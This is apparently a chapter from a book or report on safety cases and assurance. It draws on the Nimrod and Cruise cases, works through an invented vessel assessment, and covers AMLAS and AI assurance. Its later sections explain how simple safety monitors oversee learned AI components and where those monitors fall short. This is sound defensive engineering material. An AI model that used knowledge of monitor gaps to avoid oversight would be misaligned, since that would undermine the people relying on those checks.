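### Nimrod: "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct.

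The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team prepared the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave concludes that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Those years were weak evidence about this hazard, since the duct had been there for most of them and a fleet with a rare, fatal flaw could easily have built up the same record.

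The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* sets out what the case got wrong:

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| the zone where the fire broke out had fire detection and suppression | it had neither |
| the hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started | it was routinely in use throughout flight |
| insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | the insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was partly in poor condition |
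| a fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 |

Each of these is a failure of correctness. Together they suggest a failure of objectivity, because all four errors make the aircraft look safer.

The case listed the fire hazard as H73. But BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left that way. The project team later rated H73 "tolerable".

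QinetiQ's job was to catch such things, but it signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. An adviser who has not read a case is as likely to sign a bad one as a good one, so the signature had a likelihood ratio of 1. It may also have done harm if it led others to believe that somebody had checked the work.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave says that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base, the people with most to lose, helped to write its safety case, and that very few knew it existed.

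### Cruise: a true account with a gap

QinetiQ could have read the reports, but the regulators who investigated a crash involving Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, depended on Cruise to tell them what had happened.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

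Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the firm reported in January 2024. When Cruise staff met officials the day after the crash, they planned to play the full video without explaining what it showed. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly, and the staff did not mention the dragging, although the company knew about it. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, also omitted the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

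An account that describes the first driver's collision, the second impact and the stop, but omits the dragging, can mislead even if every sentence is accurate. The omission makes the account incomplete. The account also fails to be objective, because the party with the most to lose decided what to mention. An uninvolved witness who had watched the whole video would be very unlikely to have left the dragging out.

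Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intention to deceive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since prosecutors had their own powers and documents. A regulator should be able to learn what a car did without having to work out the company's motives. If the complete recording were delivered automatically after every injury, the company could not choose what to disclose from it.

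### Do safety cases invite the bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. In hazard analysis, engineers look for ways the system could cause harm, which directs their attention to evidence that a team hoping to show it is safe would overlook.

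Haddon-Cave largely agrees, calling many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He warns that diagrams with "the system is safe" at the top can lead people to fit the argument to the answer they want. He endorses advice from York researchers John McDermid and Tim Kelly to argue instead that "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work is needed. His review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" for the same reason. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected this one, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

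The Nimrod case only partly supports Leveson's argument. People believed the aircraft was safe because of its long service, not because of a safety case. Hazard analysis did find H73, but the project team then convinced itself that the hazard was tolerable. A team that wants approval can be biased in rating hazards as well as in looking for them, so a change of name or method would probably not have been enough. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable when people use them properly.

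### Searching for the opposite

One remedy is to make the search for contrary evidence part of assurance work. Haugen observes that sometimes the only way to justify a claim is to look hard for proof that it is false and fail to find any. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, requires a safety case to identify its own areas of significant optimism, uncertainty and weakness. Inspectors should worry if a case lists none, just as Dstl worries when a team has no negative evidence.

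A team can also search for errors without really trying. Software engineers can measure how thorough a search is by *error seeding*. Suppose someone plants ten false statements in the robot's safety case without telling the reviewers, who find eight of them along with 12 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found about 80 per cent of those too. The case then had about 15 genuine errors (12 / 0.8), of which three remain. This estimate is rough, and too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the genuine ones. The method can still detect reviewers who sign without reading, because they will find none of the planted errors.

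### Fixing the criteria first

The analyst who removed five late stops could not have done so if the team had agreed beforehand which trials to exclude. The team should also fix the number of trials, the pass mark and what happens after a failure. Take the hard test that 99 per cent of safe robots pass and only 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If the developer may run the test five times and report only a pass, and the attempts are independent, an unsafe robot gets through with probability:

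1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Almost every safe robot also passes, so the likelihood ratio of the reported pass falls from 9.9 to about 2.4. The paperwork for that pass would look the same in both cases.

A related rule applies to auditors, who may offer either "reasonable" assurance or a weaker, "limited" kind. The Financial Reporting Council does not accept a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance as a reason to switch to limited assurance.

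Medicine offers some evidence that fixing criteria in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because other things changed over the same years, including the standard care that new treatments had to beat. Still, the size of the drop suggests that many earlier successes depended on researchers' freedom to choose what counted as success.

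### Does outside review work?

An outside reviewer who checks only that the developer followed its procedures can do little good. Haddon-Cave complains that audits of safety cases tend to be limited in this way. He quotes a former railway inspector, who told an earlier inquiry that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, provides experimental evidence about who should pay the reviewer. It reports a trial with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee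 from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report pollution as within the limit when it was above it, and the plants in this group also polluted less.

All the auditors in the trial were outsiders, so being an outsider had not been enough. The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the fear of a second measurement. A regulator who copies the scheme should therefore keep both.

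Neither study concerns safety cases. Leveson complained in 2011 that most writing about the value of safety cases was opinion, with little data on whether they work. An assessor who uses these remedies for an autonomous system is relying on evidence from medicine and pollution control, where a drug trial or a chimney reading has a much clearer right answer than a judgement about a hazard.

### What outsiders don't know

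People who are too distant from a project can miss errors that its users would notice. Haddon-Cave describes consultants who wrote safety cases for aircraft they might never have seen. The Military Aviation Authority believes that anyone who operated the Nimrod would have spotted the error about when the hot-air duct was in use. Haddon-Cave therefore wanted the armed services to write these cases themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, while a separate authority regulated them. ONR similarly wants the users of a nuclear safety case to help prepare it, and wants it written so that others can review it independently.

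Reviewers also need the skills to assess the system. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, a study of British naval practice by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes one group of authorities that certifies machines and another that trains people. Neither is equipped to judge a learned system, because assessing its training data takes data scientists. Many people with those skills work for developers, and hiring them as reviewers raises a long-standing concern in auditing about reviewers who recently worked for the client. Keeping the same reviewer for years builds knowledge of the system, but auditors' rules treat such long association as a threat to objectivity.

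Access is easier to arrange. The Financial Reporting Council advises practitioners to get the client to agree at the start that they may see all relevant records and speak to anyone they need to. If a developer refuses an assessor this access, the refusal is useful information even before the first trial.

For most systems, it makes sense for insiders to supply knowledge and outsiders to control the choices that bias could affect. The robot's engineers can set up the light beam and explain how the brakes work. The assessor can choose the 200 trials once the software is final, set the exclusions and copy the recordings before anyone scores them. For the most critical algorithms, Dstl goes further and wants an independent team to do the testing with independent data. That costs more, and the team will need time to learn what the developers already know.

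## How do the four judgements combine into a decision to deploy?

After an assessor has judged the evidence on all four tests, someone still has to decide whether people may use the system. The example below, in which all figures are invented, follows one claim to that decision.

A small uncrewed vessel surveys the seabed. It combines radar and camera data to avoid collisions, like the vessels that Barker and colleagues discuss. Its owner wants to use it on a test range, where patrol boats keep other traffic out, and in a harbour full of ferries, yachts and kayaks. The claim is the same for both places: "This vessel, running this software and working by day in clear weather, will pass within 10 metres of another craft no more than once in ten 100-day seasons on average."

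The developer offers five pieces of evidence:

- **Simulation:** a million simulated encounters with one other boat in open water, with 5 close passes.
- **Sea trials:** 300 encounters on the range with a remote-controlled target boat, with no close passes.
- **Photographs:** a test on 20,000 pictures of harbour craft, of which the software found 97 per cent.
- **Stop drills:** 60 drills in which range staff watching a shore radar had to stop the vessel by remote control. They stopped it in time every time.
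- **Hazard analysis:** a list of hazards drawn up by the developer and the range staff, and reviewed by an outside mariner.

The assessor finds that an engineer removed another 1,500 photographs as "unusable" after seeing the scores. Most show low sun on the water, and the software had missed the craft in 900 of them. With those pictures restored, it misses 1,500 craft in 21,500, or 7 per cent instead of 3. Her judgements are:

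| Evidence | Complete for | Correct | Relevant to | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | range | yes | range | yes |
| Sea trials | range | yes | range | yes |
| Photographs | neither (low sun missing) | yes | harbour | no |
| Stop drills | range | yes | range | yes |
| Hazard analysis | range | yes | both | yes |

When an owner proposes a new use for a system, the assessor has to judge completeness and relevance again. She can usually keep her judgements of correctness and objectivity, because they depend on how the evidence was produced.

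The photographs are the weakest evidence, but that matters only where the argument depends on them. Leaving them out would not weaken the case for the range, but it would remove the only evidence about kayaks from the case for the harbour.

### The range and the harbour

According to the range's log, about two yachts a season stray past the patrol boats. By the rule for failure-free tests, 300 clean trials show that the vessel fails to avoid another craft at most once in 100 encounters, and 60 clean drills show that the staff fail to stop it at most once in 20. Each figure holds with 95 per cent confidence, so both hold with at least 90. If the two kinds of failure are independent:

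close passes per season ≤ 2 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.001

That is one close pass in 1,000 seasons, far better than the claim requires. If the collision avoidance never worked, the staff alone would still keep the rate to 2 × 1/20, or one close pass in ten seasons, which just meets the limit. The assessor recommends approval for the range by day, in clear weather, with staff at the shore radar.

In the harbour the vessel would meet about 60 craft a day, or 6,000 a season, with nobody watching. A failure rate of one in 100 would allow 60 close passes a season. To meet the limit, the vessel could fail only once in 60,000 encounters. Showing that by testing alone would take 180,000 harbour encounters without a failure, which would take one vessel more than eight years. A close pass in the harbour could kill a kayaker, so the harbour authority might well want a stricter limit. The assessor recommends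 refusal, although she has no evidence that the vessel is unsafe there.

### Why a million good results do not help

The developer objects that the simulation already meets the harbour's limit. Five close passes in a million encounters would mean only 0.03 in a season of 6,000 encounters. The simulation is correct, and an outside team set the pass criterion in advance.

But the simulator contains no kayaks, so a vessel that could not detect them would have scored the same. Each simulated pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether the vessel can detect kayaks, and so do a million passes combined. If one harbour encounter in 20 involves a kayak, a vessel that could not detect them would miss all 300 it met in a season.

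Each of the four tests rules out a different way for an unsafe system to produce a good result. If even one of these explanations remains open, the good result doesn't show that the system is safe, however firmly the assessor has excluded the others. Averaging scores across the tests can hide such a gap. Suppose she scores each item of evidence out of 10 on each test. For the harbour, the simulation might get 10, 10, 10 and 0, while a modest set of harbour trials gets 7 on every test. The simulation has the higher average, 7.5, even though it is useless for this purpose. Comparing the lowest scores, 0 and 7, correctly ranks the trials higher.

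Gaps in coverage and a lack of objectivity are easier to repair than a lack of relevance, since running the simulation another million times would not make it relevant to kayaks. Another item of evidence can fill a gap in coverage, so the assessor makes her final judgement of completeness on all the evidence together. She can make up for a lack of objectivity by checking everything herself, as she did when she restored the 1,500 photographs.

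### Trade-offs between the tests

Developers have limited money and must choose which tests to improve, even though no test can replace another. Suppose the vessel's developer can afford either 200,000 simulated harbour encounters or 100 real ones with a skipper aboard. The simulation would cover thousands of combinations of tide, light and traffic, but if the simulated kayaks return too strong a radar echo, all 200,000 results share that error. The real encounters are more relevant but would miss most of the combinations. A sensible plan is to spend some of the money on real encounters with kayaks, use them to validate the simulator, and buy the broad simulation only if the results agree.

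The developer may also have to trade completeness against correctness. With a budget for 60,000 labels, the developer could label 60,000 photographs once each or 20,000 photographs three times each. If each labeller is wrong 3 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong about 0.26 per cent of the time. The larger set is better for finding kinds of craft that the software misses, but its less accurate labels make it harder to measure a low error rate.

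Making evidence more objective can make it less relevant. An outside team may take three months to test the vessel, and by then the developer may have released new software. The owner can postpone the update or ask the team to repeat the trials that it could affect. For the harbour, I would postpone the update unless it fixes a known danger.

### Judgement, fuzzy scores and probabilities

The assessor reached both recommendations by *expert judgement*. She read the evidence, worked out what the argument needed and made up her mind. An expert can take account of anything, including an engineer's habit of deleting photographs, but another expert might decide differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", which sets out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision, so that others can see where they disagree.

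Standish represents judgements about evidence with *fuzzy logic*, in which something can belong partly to a category. For example, a quality score of 7 out of 10 might count as 0.6 "high" and 0.4 "medium". A rule might be "if quality is high and contribution is high, then confidence is high". In a common form of fuzzy logic, a rule applies only as strongly as its weaker condition, so if quality is 0.6 high and contribution is 0.9 high, confidence is 0.6 high. Standish's tool also accounts for cost and time, and searches for efficient sets of evidence. He tried it on defence case studies and concluded that a varied set of evidence can achieve the same level of compliance as a full process-based approach.

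A fuzzy method's rules determine whether strength in one claim can offset weakness in another. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) describe their method, Certus, which has nine levels of belief from "reject" to "certain". Users can give a claim either the lowest level among the claims that support it or roughly the average of their levels. Using the average for the vessel in the harbour would repeat the mistake about the simulation.

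The third approach carries *probabilities* up through the argument. Suppose the vessel's case needs twenty claims to be true, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, her confidence that all twenty are true is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If she doesn't know whether the claims are independent, she can add up her doubts about each. Twenty doubts of 1 per cent make 20 per cent, so she can be at least 80 per cent confident that all twenty claims are true. If the claims are independent, she would have to be about 99.95 per cent sure of each to be 99 per cent sure of them all.

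Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either calculation for general use, although they had proposed both. In a large case the result is always very low, and it depends little on what the argument actually is. They now choose the calculation according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. Their example has three claims with confidence of 90, 85 and 80 per cent. The situations in the second column are invented:

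| How the claims support the larger one | Example from the vessel | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| all must be true, and nobody knows how they depend on each other | three assumptions about the sensors | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
| all must be true, and they are independent | three unrelated parts work | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| each step builds on the one before | the vessel detects a craft, chooses a course, then turns | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 76% |
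| each covers a separate share of the risk (50, 30 and 20%) | ferries, yachts and kayaks | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.80 | 86.5% |
| each removes doubts about the same claim in an independent way | three different checks for the same software fault | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidence in each later step given that the earlier ones succeeded.)

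Multiplying confidence levels is sometimes right. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) considers a claim that a company will take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of cyber attack, update its safety case and then take the system offline. With confidence of 48, 81 and 56 per cent in the three steps, multiplying gives about 22 per cent confidence in the claim.

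The choice of row can matter more than the figures that go into it. A developer who wants approval will be tempted to choose the last row, which is valid only if the checks fail independently. The case should therefore include as careful an argument for the chosen relationship as for the claims.

### Graydon and Holloway's objection

In the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve numerical methods. They reworked the inventors' own examples and found that nine of the methods gave implausible results. They had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

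One of their examples is an argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the calculated support for safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still rated the argument acceptable. The support dropped to 0.08 when they then counted 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it.

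When Graydon and Holloway used another method and lowered confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent. Few of the methods' inventors explained how to use a result to make a decision, so a reader could not tell whether 80 per cent was ample or far too low. No one had a trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors must enter. Graydon and Holloway conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

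Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from applying numbers to bad arguments. In their method, assessors calculate only after they have checked that the argument is sound and dealt with its defeaters. One hazard with very bad evidence makes the argument unsound, so the assessors stop and correct the case before any good evidence can hide the problem. They would also reject a hazard list that is almost certainly incomplete. If the list passes, they multiply their confidence that the developers have dealt with the listed hazards by their confidence that the list is complete. For example, confidences of 90 and 85 per cent give 76.5 per cent.

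This answers the example of the hidden hazard well, and it suits the vessel. The harbour case fails at the first stage because its hazard list is incomplete, so the assessor has no reason to calculate anything.

The reply is less convincing about how people divide up hazards. Averaging two claims held with 95 and 50 per cent confidence gives 72.5 per cent, but if someone splits the stronger claim into ten, each still at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and confidence in the smaller claims would change too, but that depends on assessors noticing that it should change. Checking soundness first also does not show that the final number is accurate, which was Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. For now, the numbers are more useful for finding weak points and comparing ways to spend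 money than for setting a pass mark. Bloomfield and Rushby offer them as an addition to the logical checks.

### What practitioners do

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems and had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases for the car industry, six in defence and four in aviation, with some overlap.

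| Practice or opinion | People, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| used review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| used defeaters | 12 |
| used checklists | 9 |
| used a numerical method on a real system | 2 |
| had a negative opinion of numerical methods | 13 |
| used the results to communicate with people who have an interest in the system | 14 |
| used the results to support a decision to deploy | 6 |

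One participant's team found about 25 new problems when it first used defeaters, although it had already written several safety cases for the product. About half of the problems were hard to fix. Other participants said they did not know when to stop looking for defeaters. Some also criticised review, including one who thought people relied on it too much.

The critics of numerical methods doubted the inputs, the results and whether they could defend a figure to a regulator. Some held that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". But 11 of the 13 critics knew of such methods and had never used one on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The study is good evidence that these practitioners distrust the methods, but weak evidence that the methods fail in use.

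Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and 13 of the participants were in North America, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also asked open questions, so participants may have forgotten to mention a method they had used, which could partly explain the low figure for deployment decisions.

Thirteen participants named extra work as a barrier. Diemert and Weber estimate that scoring a case with about 350 elements would take 13 hours with Certus, 14 with a method based on Bayesian networks and 26 with one based on Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents belief and uncertainty separately. The estimates come from a model that assumes each judgement about a piece of evidence takes five minutes, and these judgements account for 11 of Certus's 13 hours. Five minutes is too short to properly judge the vessel's million simulated encounters, so the estimates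 are closer to the time needed to enter judgements than to reach them.

### Who accepts the remaining risk?

The assessor can recommend approval, but somebody else has to accept the remaining risk. Kapusta and colleagues would have that person compare the risk with operational needs, policy and the organisation's risk tolerance. They count risk from not understanding the system well enough as part of the remaining risk.

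The vessel's developer should not decide whether to accept the risk, because it gains from approval. The range commander can accept the risk on the range because she controls who enters, her staff can stop the vessel, and she can end the trials if the yachts become more frequent. She has no such control in the harbour, so she cannot accept the risk on behalf of kayakers there. That decision belongs to an authority that is responsible for everyone on the water and can order the vessel out.

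The commander should record her decision in the assurance case, as Bloomfield and Rushby advise. She might write: "We have not shown that the vessel avoids yachts more than 99 times in 100. I accept this for one season because my staff can stop the vessel. The vessel stops work if the shore radar fails, and this approval lapses if the software changes."

The refusal should be just as specific, so that the owner knows what would change it. The developer could restore the deleted photographs, run trials in the harbour with a skipper aboard, and ask harbour pilots and kayakers to extend the hazard list. Barker and colleagues report that most autonomous vessels so far have gained approval case by case, for limited conditions. The harbour authority could do the same, starting with a quiet hour after dawn, with a skipper aboard who logs every intervention.

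## Can learned and general-purpose AI systems meet the standard?

The survey vessel's developer could show the harbour authority the line of code that turns the rudder, but could not point to a line that made the camera software miss 900 craft in low sun, because that software learned from photographs and has no written rule about glare.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists three ways AI assurance can fail. It may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public. For a learned component such as the vessel's camera software, the main worry is weak techniques. For a general-purpose system, such as a language model that writes, programs and carries out tasks, it is also hard to know which risks to address.

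### No line of code to point to

Suppose the office robot must brake for any obstacle closer than 1.2 metres. In conventional software, an engineer can trace that requirement to the line of code that compares the measured distance with 1.2 metres, and trace that line back to the requirement.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides verification into three tasks, which are much easier with such a trace. Engineers show that the specification meets the requirements (*intent*) and that the program meets the specification (*correctness*). A program may also contain parts that no requirement called for, as when it needs two mathematical functions but comes with a library of hundreds. Engineers show that these parts do no unacceptable harm (*innocuity*).

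The robot's camera software is a neural network. A training program adjusted its millions of numerical weights until its answers fitted a set of labelled pictures. No single weight means "find people half hidden by a door frame", and nobody has specified in pixels what a person looks like, so reading the weights cannot establish intent or correctness. It cannot establish innocuity either, because nobody can separate the part of the network that responds to people from a part that responds to the carpet. Researchers have made some networks misread traffic signs by putting small stickers on the signs, and no requirement had called for that behaviour.

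Repairs are also harder to check. A programmer who changes one line can usually work out what depends on it, but retraining can change every weight. Retraining the network to recognise people on crutches may make it miss people it used to find, so the team has to repeat all the tests. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) adds that components people can only partly interpret complicate certification and human accountability.

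The team can still trace a requirement to data by pointing to the pictures of half-hidden people it used for training and the separate pictures it used for testing. Data and tests then have to support the part of the argument that engineers would otherwise have supported by examining the code.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's method for building that argument is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), published by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues in 2021. At each of its six stages, the team produces evidence and a piece of the safety case, and may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. The figures below are invented and show the method applied to the robot's camera software.

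In *safety assurance scoping*, the team works out what the learned component must contribute to the safety of the whole system. The robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, and someone walking towards it covers about 1.7 metres as it stops. The camera software must therefore report a person before they come within 2.75 metres, and the team sets the distance at 3 metres. The evidence is a description of the robot, its surroundings and the component's role, together with the safety requirements the team has given the component.

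In the *safety requirements* stage, the team turns "report a person at 3 metres" into requirements it can measure in a model. The margin is 25 centimetres, and the robot and walker get about 15 centimetres closer between pictures, so the software can miss one picture but not two in a row. The requirement also has to hold in half-lit corridors and for people on crutches. This stage produces the written requirements and the results of validating them, for example in a review by people who know the building.

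*Data management* starts with requirements that the data be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Pictures taken from the robot's height, for example, are more relevant than pictures taken by a standing adult. The team collects separate data sets for training the model, testing it during development and final verification. It keeps the requirements and their justification, a log of how it produced the data, and the results of checking the data against the requirements. Accuracy is a particular problem for large training sets. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, developers often have another AI system label these sets, and such labels are not high quality.

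During *model learning*, the developers train candidate models and compare them on the second set of pictures. Their evidence is the test results and a log of their design choices and the reasons for them. If the log shows that the team tried forty models and kept the best, luck probably contributed to that model's score.

*Model verification* uses the third set, which the developers must not have seen. If the pictures come from 600 separate walks past the robot and the software never misses two pictures in a row, the rule for failure-free tests gives 95 per cent confidence that it fails on at most one walk in 200. The evidence is the result and a log showing that the verification data stayed separate from development.

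In *model deployment*, the team puts the software into the robot and tests the two together in realistic scenarios. It records the mistakes the rest of the robot must tolerate, such as losing sight of a person behind a trolley. It also decides how the robot will detect in service that an assumption no longer holds, perhaps because the lens is dirty.

AMLAS gives an assessor much to inspect, and each stage covers a question she would otherwise have to ask. But if 200 people a day walk past the robot, a failure on one walk in 200 means one failure a day, and more walks would lower that one-in-200 limit slowly. The team also cannot use its understanding of the network to argue that the network will succeed on the next walk, as it could with the braking program. Bloomfield and Rushby regard methods of this general kind, which combine requirements, hazards and carefully chosen training data, as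 good practice, but they do not think these methods yet provide an adequate basis for assuring what a system perceives.

### A simple monitor or a better model?

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two responses. On the *dependability* view, the assurance case should rest as little as possible on the AI and as much as possible on components around it that engineers understand. For example, a *safety monitor*, or guard, can check the AI's behaviour while it runs and intervene when necessary. On the *trustworthiness* view, developers should seek confidence in the AI itself through careful training, testing, internal restrictions and automated examination. They see a continuum between the two views and place themselves towards the dependability end.

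The dependability approach works best when a hazard has a boundary that simple equipment can measure. For example, an uncrewed aircraft may be safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI does.

The same approach can keep the office robot off the stairs. Suppose its learned navigation would drive onto them once in 1,000 hours. A monitor without any machine learning reads the robot's position from beacons in the floor and cuts the power two metres from the top step. The assessor has examined its short program and is 99 per cent sure that it has no fault. If she is right, the robot never reaches the stairs. If she is wrong, the worst case is that the monitor never works:

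chance of reaching the stairs in an hour ≤ 0.01 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

The calculation assumes that a faulty monitor fails whenever it is needed, so it does not require the monitor and the navigation to fail independently. Broken beacons and other hardware failures need a separate figure. Showing the same limit by testing the navigation alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure.

Sometimes the owner can make such a monitor possible by changing the system's job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track, so that it doesn't need the sophisticated perception required to share a road.

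A monitor for a car in traffic needs information on where other road users are, and the only good source may be the learned software it is supposed to check. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and never correctly predicted her path, so even a perfect monitor relying on that software could not have checked the car's plan against where she was heading.

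A cruder monitor can do without learned perception by braking for anything close ahead. But this targets forward collisions, which make up only some of the 37 accident categories in one study of human drivers. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. The monitor must also raise very few false alarms. If it checks 20 pictures a second, it makes 72,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm in 100,000 checks would stop the car needlessly about every 83 minutes.

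These limits are the best argument for the trustworthiness view. If a car must recognise pedestrians and only learned software does it well, people need grounds for confidence in that software. A simple monitor can keep a robot off the stairs, but it can't detect many other harms, such as a false statement in a letter, because they have no boundary it can measure.

The trustworthiness view lacks a method that provides enough confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that techniques for guaranteeing *robustness*, meaning that small changes in the input do not abruptly change the output, work only for relatively simple systems. A robust network can also be inaccurate, for example if it consistently classifies a man as a lamp-post. Researchers have linked some learned concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but Bloomfield and Rushby judged in 2025 that this was still some way from the understanding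 that assurance needs. They call assurance strong if it supports a failure rate of around one in a billion, modest for one in a million and weak for one in 1,000, a level that the 600 clean walks do not quite reach.

The dependability view is therefore the better starting point whenever someone can build a simple monitor, because the assessor can check the monitor more thoroughly than the model. If nobody can build one, the assurance case has to rely partly on the AI, and it should state how much. A team that relies on its network to miss no more than one person in 200 can then check whether the rest of the system can tolerate that miss rate.

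Monitors can also give early warning. *Safety performance indicators* track smaller claims that support an important one. For example, the claim that a robot will not hit anyone might depend on a smaller claim that it keeps a metre away from people. Coming closer than that does not in itself hurt anyone, but if it happens often across many robots, the design or the safety case probably has a flaw.

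### A model with no fixed job

The robot's camera software at least has one task in one building. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby set out eight steps of traditional safety engineering and consider which ones AI makes difficult. The robot entries below are examples of how the steps apply.

| Step | The robot's camera software | A general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | two office floors | unknown until someone builds an application |
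| 2. State what the system must do | find people within 3 metres | almost anything a user asks |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | missed people, false detections | depend on the application |
| 4. Set safety requirements | never miss two pictures in a row | depend on the hazards |
| 5. Validate those requirements | check that 3 metres is enough | must wait for steps 1 to 4 |
| 6. Specify how the system works | hard, because the behaviour is learned | hard for the same reason |
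| 7. Verify the system | hard, because tests only sample its behaviour | hard for the same reason |
| 8. Complete the assurance case | possible for modest claims or with a monitor | possible for a particular application |

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft accidents due to system failures to step 5, sometimes combined with mistakes in earlier steps. They report no accident that resulted from a failure at step 7. The developer of a general-purpose model can't properly carry out step 5 or any of the earlier steps alone, so even a perfect method of verifying neural networks would leave the most dangerous gap open. The proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI, which would use a formal specification, a model of the world and a verifier, explicitly covers only steps 1, 4 and 7.

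Developers could instead define the worst events that a system must withstand, as nuclear engineers do when they choose the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can list enough such events for AI. They also warn against considering only catastrophes, because people use these systems on a vast scale. If a model gave harmful advice in one conversation in 10 million and held a billion conversations a day, it would give harmful advice 100 times a day.

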